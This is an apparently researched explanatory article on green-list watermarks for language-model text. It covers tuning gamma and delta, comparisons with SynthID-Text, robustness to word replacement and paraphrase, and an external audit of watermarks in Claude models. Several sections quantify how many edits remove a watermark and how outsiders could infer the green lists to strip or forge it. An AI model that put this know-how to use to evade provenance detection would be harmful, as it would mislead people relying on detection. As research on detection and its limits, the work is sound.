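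They concluded that watermarking does not significantly affect performance and that it affects larger models less. The averages support this, but results varied by task. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, even the largest model's score fell from 33.5 to 31.6. The smallest model's score on the programming test HumanEval fell from 12.8 to 9.8, but that test has only 164 problems, so the difference is five programs.

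A bigger limitation of these benchmarks is that they used δ = 1, which is too weak to detect reliably on a chat model. In the same paper, Guanaco-7B, a LLaMA model trained to follow instructions, answered 1,000 instructions in a test repeated with 10 keys. With h = 1, γ = 0.25 and a false positive rate of 10⁻⁵, the detector caught 2% of the watermarked answers at δ = 1, 41% at δ = 2, 77% at δ = 3 and 88% at δ = 4.

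The 41% detected at δ = 2 is far below the 99.4% detected for OPT-1.3B with the same γ and δ. Models trained to follow instructions are more certain of their next token, which tends to lower the detection rate, but other differences tend to lower it too. The answers averaged only about 150 scored tokens, the threshold was stricter, and the detector counted each repeated pair of tokens once, so loops could not inflate the score. The experiment does not separate these causes, but its conditions are closer to those in which an operator would use a watermark.

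A stronger bonus makes the watermark easier to detect but changes the meaning of the text more. As δ rose from 1 to 4, the average similarity in meaning between marked and unmarked answers to the same prompt fell from 0.63 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical. Two unmarked answers would also differ, so the drop is more informative than the scores themselves. Most of the drop came after δ = 2, which is also where detection started to become useful.

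### Choosing gamma and delta

These trade-offs leave an operator to find good settings by trial and error. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heuristic Tuning*, propose to calculate them instead. They measure distortion by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over marked text, of the logarithm of each token's marked probability divided by its original one. They estimate it as

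$$D = \delta\gamma' - \ln\bigl(1+\gamma(e^{\delta}-1)\bigr)$$

where γ′ is the share of green tokens in marked text, which comes from the earlier soft-rule formula with g = γ.

For any γ, a larger δ means more distortion. An operator can therefore set a limit on D, find the largest δ within that limit for each γ, and choose the pair with the highest detection rate. The operator can also start with a target detection rate and find the pair that meets it with the least distortion.

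Wang and colleagues found that larger green lists do better for detection rates of 80% or more. Kirchenbauer et al. (2023) had favored a small list because no other setting they plotted beat γ = 0.1 on both average z-score and perplexity.

The two results are compatible, because a higher average z-score does not always mean fewer misses. By these formulas, γ = 0.5 with δ = 2 and γ = 0.25 with δ = 1.65 distort the text equally (D is about 0.33). Over 50 tokens, the smaller list gives a higher average z-score, 6.3 against 5.4, but its green count also varies more from text to text, with a standard deviation of 3.4 tokens against 2.3 if tokens are independent. At a 5% false positive rate, the average green count is 4.2 standard deviations above the threshold with the smaller list and 5.8 with the larger one. The table above offers some support at δ = 1, where γ = 0.5 gave both better detection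 and lower perplexity than γ = 0.25.

The formulas, however, optimistically assume that the green list's share of the probability is close to γ at every position before the software adds the bonus. This is reasonable when probability is spread over many tokens, but after "Barack" the green share is close to 0 or 1. In effect, the formulas describe text with the highest possible spike entropy. For γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, they predict 176 green tokens out of 200, whereas OPT-1.3B produced an average of 159.5.

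Wang and colleagues report that predicted and measured green rates fall close to a straight line. But they fitted the slope of that line to the data, so a formula that was always 10% too high would pass this check. Their settings reached a given detection rate with less distortion than a grid search or two earlier methods. The main tests used small models, 50-token texts and a false positive rate of 5%, which is much too high to support an accusation. The method looks useful for narrowing the search for settings, but an operator would still have to measure detection on the model and kind of text in question.

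### Comparison with SynthID-Text and other schemes

Even a well-tuned green-list watermark may offer a worse trade-off between detectability and text quality than another scheme. Google has used an alternative, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini models. It draws candidate tokens from the model's distribution and runs a tournament among them, in which pseudorandom scores decide which ones advance.

Fernandez, Sander and colleagues compared several watermarks, including the green list, Aaronson's scheme, SynthID-Text and MorphMark, a variant of the green list that adjusts its strength to the probability of the green tokens at each position. They had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rephrase 100 passages from Dickens of about 200 tokens each. With ordinary random sampling, Aaronson's scheme gave the best combination of quality and detection, followed by SynthID-Text and MorphMark. The plain green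 list did less well. Beam search improved the green list considerably, as the 2023 paper would suggest, and also improved SynthID-Text.

All the schemes performed poorly on code, where a changed token can break the program. As the researchers strengthened the watermark, the green list broke programs faster than most of the other schemes. SynthID-Text did well at moderate sampling temperatures but failed at high ones, which make unlikely tokens more common. No scheme achieved high rates of both working programs and detection. These rankings may not fully apply to ordinary generation, because a model that rephrases a text has to keep its meaning and so has less freedom. The tests also used a context width of 2.

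A detector can try to compensate for low entropy by ignoring the predictable positions. It then needs a language model to find them, which gives up one of the green list's main advantages, detection without a model. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues found that this helped only some configurations, where the typical improvement was at most 20%.

Better models may make the problem worse. In the same study, larger models preserved meaning better but carried weaker watermarks, because their output had lower entropy. The contrast was sharpest on code, where the study used Aaronson's scheme. At a temperature of 1.4, 71% of the programs from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model worked, and the detector caught 29% of those at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. For the 70-billion-parameter model, 90% worked and the detector caught almost none. This suggests that the largest model in the LLaMA benchmarks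 may have lost the least partly because the watermark had little effect on its output.

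## Does the watermark survive editing, and can outsiders find it?

The detection rates so far are for text exactly as the model wrote it, but people shorten, correct and rewrite model output, sometimes to hide where it came from. Kirchenbauer and colleagues required, among other things, that nobody could remove a watermark without changing a significant fraction of the tokens. The watermark meets this requirement in long texts. But a thorough rewrite does change that many tokens, and at a strict threshold the detector then misses many short texts.

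### Why one edit disturbs two scores

With a context width of 1, each token determines the green list for the next one, so replacing a token can change both its own score and the next token's. If someone changes "a large dog" to "a big dog", the detector checks "big" against the list that follows "a", and "dog" against the list that follows "big" instead of the one that follows "large".

The original paper works out the worst case for the hard rule. A marked text of 1,000 tokens starts with 1,000 green ones. An editor who knows the lists changes 200 tokens, each time choosing a red replacement that also turns the next token red. That leaves 600 green tokens, and

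$$z = \frac{600 - 500}{\sqrt{1000 \times 0.25}} \approx 6.3$$

which is still well above the threshold of 4. Bringing z down to zero would take 250 changes, in line with the paper's estimate that removal takes roughly a quarter of the tokens. Getting just below 4 takes 219. Shorter texts are easier: 36 changes, or 18%, are enough for 200 tokens.

An editor who doesn't know the lists does half as much damage with each change, because each of the two affected scores has an even chance of staying green. After 200 such changes, the text would still have about 800 green tokens and a z-score of 19. These figures overstate the watermark's robustness for text marked with the soft rule, which starts with fewer green tokens.

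### Replacing words at random

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the soft rule on about 490 texts of 200 tokens generated by OPT-1.3B, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. T5-Large, a smaller language model, replaced randomly chosen words with others that fitted the surrounding text, without access to the lists. The table shows the share of texts still detected at z = 4, alongside a rough model's predictions.

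| Words replaced | Pairs surviving (model) | Average z, sampling (model) | Detected, sampling | Detected, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 8.4 | 98.4% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 81% | 6.8 | 81.9% | 83.4% |
| 30% | 49% | 4.1 | 35.3% | 65.2% |
| 50% | 25% | 2.1 | 9.4% | 46.4% |
| 70% | 9% | 0.8 | 3.9% | 29.9% |

This model of editing assumes that a token carries the watermark signal only if both it and the token before it survive. If an editor changes a fraction ε of the tokens at random, a fraction (1−ε)² of these pairs survives. The other tokens are green about as often as chance predicts, so the average z-score falls to (1−ε)² times its original value. That value is 8.4, based on an average of 159.5 green tokens in the unedited texts.

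The model underestimates the effect of light editing. With an average z of 6.8, few texts should fall below 4, yet 18% did. One likely reason is that a word can consist of several tokens, so replacing 10% of the words can affect more than 10% of the tokens.

The same 10% of replacements lowered AUC by only 0.01. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Unmarked texts score around zero, so an edited text with a z-score of 3.5 scores higher than nearly all of them. If every edited text scored exactly 3.5, AUC would be 0.9998, but a detector with a threshold of z = 4 would catch none of them. An operator needs a threshold like that to avoid false accusations, and at z = 4 the replacements raised the share of marked texts missed from 1.6% to 18.1%.

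The edits also made the text worse. Replacing 30% of the words roughly tripled perplexity, raising it by about 15 points. The damage was this large because a weak model swapped words at random positions. The original paper assumes that an editor has only weaker models, since someone with an equally good unmarked model would not need the marked one. A better writer, human or machine, can change as many words with less damage to the text.

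Ye (2026), in *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text*, adds a correction to the pair model, which treats a replacement token as neutral even though it may not be. In the earlier example, the marked model writes something other than "Obama" after "Barack" about 4% of the time when "Obama" is red and 0.6% of the time when it is green. So if an editor puts "Obama" back, the restored word is red almost nine times in ten, and the edit lowers the score by more than a random change would.

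### Rewriting whole texts

*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by much of the same team, tested heavier editing and introduced the WinMax detector. The team watermarked news-like text from LLaMA-7B with γ = 0.25, δ = 2 and h = 1, then had two models rewrite it, GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT at the time) and Dipper (a model built for paraphrasing). AUC was above 0.999 before rewriting. Afterwards it was above 0.85 for texts of about 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts that were originally 600 tokens long. Part of the loss came from length, because the rewrites of the 600-token texts averaged about 500 tokens from Dipper and 300 from GPT-3.5, which tended to summarize.

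An AUC of 0.9 doesn't show that the detector is usable at a strict threshold such as z = 4. If rewritten texts varied in z-score as little as unmarked texts do, that AUC would put their average z-score at about 1.8, and the detector would catch only 1 or 2% of them at z = 4. Real rewritten texts vary more, so the true rate is probably higher.

Both rewriting programs date from 2023. Ye's more recent experiments used green-list text from OPT-1.3B and Qwen3-1.7B, with γ = 0.5, δ = 2 and a hash of three preceding tokens. Ye wanted to estimate what share of a collection of documents came from a watermarked model. This requires a minimum detection rate for edited documents, which Ye calculated by assuming, among other things, that at least 30% of positions keep their signal.

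Texts with random edits met this minimum even when only about three positions in ten were intact, but texts rewritten by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, did not. For one group of 157 rewrites, the detection rate was 18 percentage points below the minimum. So rewriting by a small model can damage the watermark more than random edits that leave only 30% of positions intact, at least with this wider context. The result does not show how well the simpler h = 1 rule survives rewriting by today's best models.

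In the 2023 follow-up, people weakened the watermark more than either program did. Fourteen graduate students rewrote answers by Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, and tried to remove the watermark while keeping the meaning and length. The best three won $100 gift certificates. On average, the detector needed about 800 tokens of a writer's work to find the watermark at a false positive rate of 10⁻⁵. It needed only about 250 tokens for two of the writers, while one strong paraphraser did not submit enough text for it to find the watermark.

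The 800-token figure comes from favorable conditions. The watermark was unusually strong (δ = 4), and at that strength people in a separate comparison preferred the unmarked answer in 109 of 177 cases. The researchers also chose only passages that scored above z = 9 before rewriting. They counted tokens across several passages by the same writer, whereas a teacher or moderator may have only one.

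Even a perfect detector for this watermark would miss ideas taken from a model, because the watermark is in the choice of words. If someone writes their own essay from a model's outline, the essay carries no watermark.

### How much text makes up for a weak signal

The follow-up argues that rewriting mostly raises the amount of text the detector needs. The reasoning starts from the z-score. Let x be the green excess, the amount by which the green share of the text exceeds γ. Then T tokens contain xT more green tokens than chance predicts, and dividing by the standard deviation gives

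$$z = \frac{xT}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T = \gamma(1-\gamma)\left(\frac{z}{x}\right)^2$$

Halving the excess therefore quadruples the length needed. For γ = 0.25 and z = 4, the formula reduces to T = 3/x². An excess of 30 percentage points requires about 33 tokens, 10 points requires 300, and 1 point requires 30,000. By the same formula, the 800 tokens in the human study imply an excess of about 6 points, or 31% green tokens instead of 25%.

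At length T, the average text only just reaches the threshold, so about half of such texts go undetected. Detecting about 98% requires an average z-score of about 6, which takes 2.25 times as much text.

In the pair model, changing a fraction ε of the tokens multiplies the excess of green tokens by (1−ε)². The text length needed for detection is proportional to the inverse square of that excess, so it grows by a factor of 1/(1−ε)⁴. Changing 30% of the tokens multiplies the required length by about 4, and changing half multiplies it by 16.

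Kirchenbauer and colleagues expected some excess of green tokens to survive rewriting, since rewriters tend to reuse names and phrases from the original. In principle, even a small excess can be detected if the text is long enough, but a 300-word email may be too short. In a very long text, an excess of half a percentage point could just as well come from the key's bias toward common word pairs.

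The same formula applies when marked passages are pasted into human writing. If only a quarter of a document is marked, its excess share of green tokens is a quarter as large, so the plain z-test needs 16 times as many tokens. For 600-token documents of this kind, the follow-up reports an AUC above 0.95 in its introduction but below 0.85 in its detailed results. The higher figure is more plausible. Even if only half the tokens in the marked quarter were green, the average z-score would be 3.5, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.99. The same calculation gives an AUC of about 0.84 when a tenth of the document is marked.

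The researchers also compared the watermark with searching a log of everything the model had written. Searching the log worked as well or better on machine rewrites. The watermark worked better on passages pasted into other text, because the more text surrounds a passage, the less the whole document resembles anything in the log.

### Choosing the context width

All of this favors a context width of 1, where an edit disturbs as few scores as possible. If the hash combines the h preceding tokens in the ordinary way, changing one token also redraws the green lists for the next h tokens. A token's score therefore survives only if that token and the h before it are all unchanged. If a fraction ε of the tokens is changed, the share of scores that survive is (1−ε)^(h+1). With 30% of the tokens changed, 49% of the scores survive at h = 1 and 17% at h = 4.

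The lists are harder to keep secret when the context is narrow. At h = 1, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has only 50,000 lists, and the lists that follow common tokens are used often. With enough output, outsiders can partly infer which tokens each list favors, even if the operator never publishes the key. At h = 2 there are 2.5 billion lists. Someone who knows the lists can rewrite a text so that no surplus of green tokens remains, or forge the watermark so that the operator's model appears to have written something it did not. A wider context also helps avoid the added repetition that strong watermarks cause at h = 1.

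For the ordinary hash, Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended a width of 2 or 3 as a balance. They also proposed a compromise called self-hashing, which hashes a candidate token with each of the h tokens before it and uses the smallest result to color the candidate. That result comes from only one of the earlier tokens. An outsider cannot easily tell which one, and an edit elsewhere in the window often leaves the color unchanged.

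The paper gives 1/h as the chance that changing one token in the window changes the seed for a later token's color. This is too low, because the new token may itself have the smallest hash. If the hashes behave like random numbers, the chance is 2/(h+1), or 40% at h = 4. One edit then redraws the colors of 1.6 later tokens on average, compared with 4 under the ordinary hash and 1 at h = 1.

In the follow-up, self-hashing with h = 4 survived rewriting by GPT-3.5 better than the simple rule with h = 1, and its text was just as varied. It may survive better because the smallest hash can stay the same when a rewriter reorders nearby words or inserts a new one. Self-hashing takes more computation because the software has to color candidates one at a time, but the researchers limited this to the 40 most likely tokens. On 1,000 trivia questions, Llama-2-7B-chat answered 52.4% correctly with self-hashing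 and 52.3% without a watermark.

### Testing a model from outside

Finding out whether a model has a watermark is a different problem from learning its green lists. Detection would be easy under the hard rule, because some pairs of tokens would never appear. The soft rule only shifts probabilities, so an outsider has to distinguish the shifted probabilities from those the model would have without a watermark.

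Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried this on Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic says the models carry a version of SynthID-Text, so the audit is not a direct test of the green list. But it used a published test for green-list watermarks. That test also works on SynthID-Text in open models, because both schemes use the preceding tokens to choose which tokens to favor.

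The published test found no watermark in ten configurations on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as watermarked. Experiments on an open model showed that the test can miss an active watermark after a small change in how the software applies SynthID-Text. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a model has no watermark.

In a redesigned test in September 2026, the share of answers in which Fable chose its favorite word varied by 57 percentage points with the preceding text, after adjusting for other differences between prompts. The share varied by 7 points for Haiku 4.5 and 12 for Sonnet 5, two related models that Anthropic then listed as unmarked. The test was still inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance. Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals were concentrated in certain contexts, which could have created a pattern by itself.

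By November, Anthropic listed both related models as watermarked, and Desyatirikov tested them again. Sonnet 5's shift had risen from 12 points to 47, in a pattern close to Fable's and without any refusals. This change in the same model is the audit's best evidence for a watermark. Haiku 4.5 still showed almost no shift, at 13 points, and Desyatirikov could not explain why. An unwatermarked open model produced a shift of 59 points on a similar test, so a large shift alone is weak evidence of a watermark. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation for Fable's result, but could not check this without access to Anthropic's detector.
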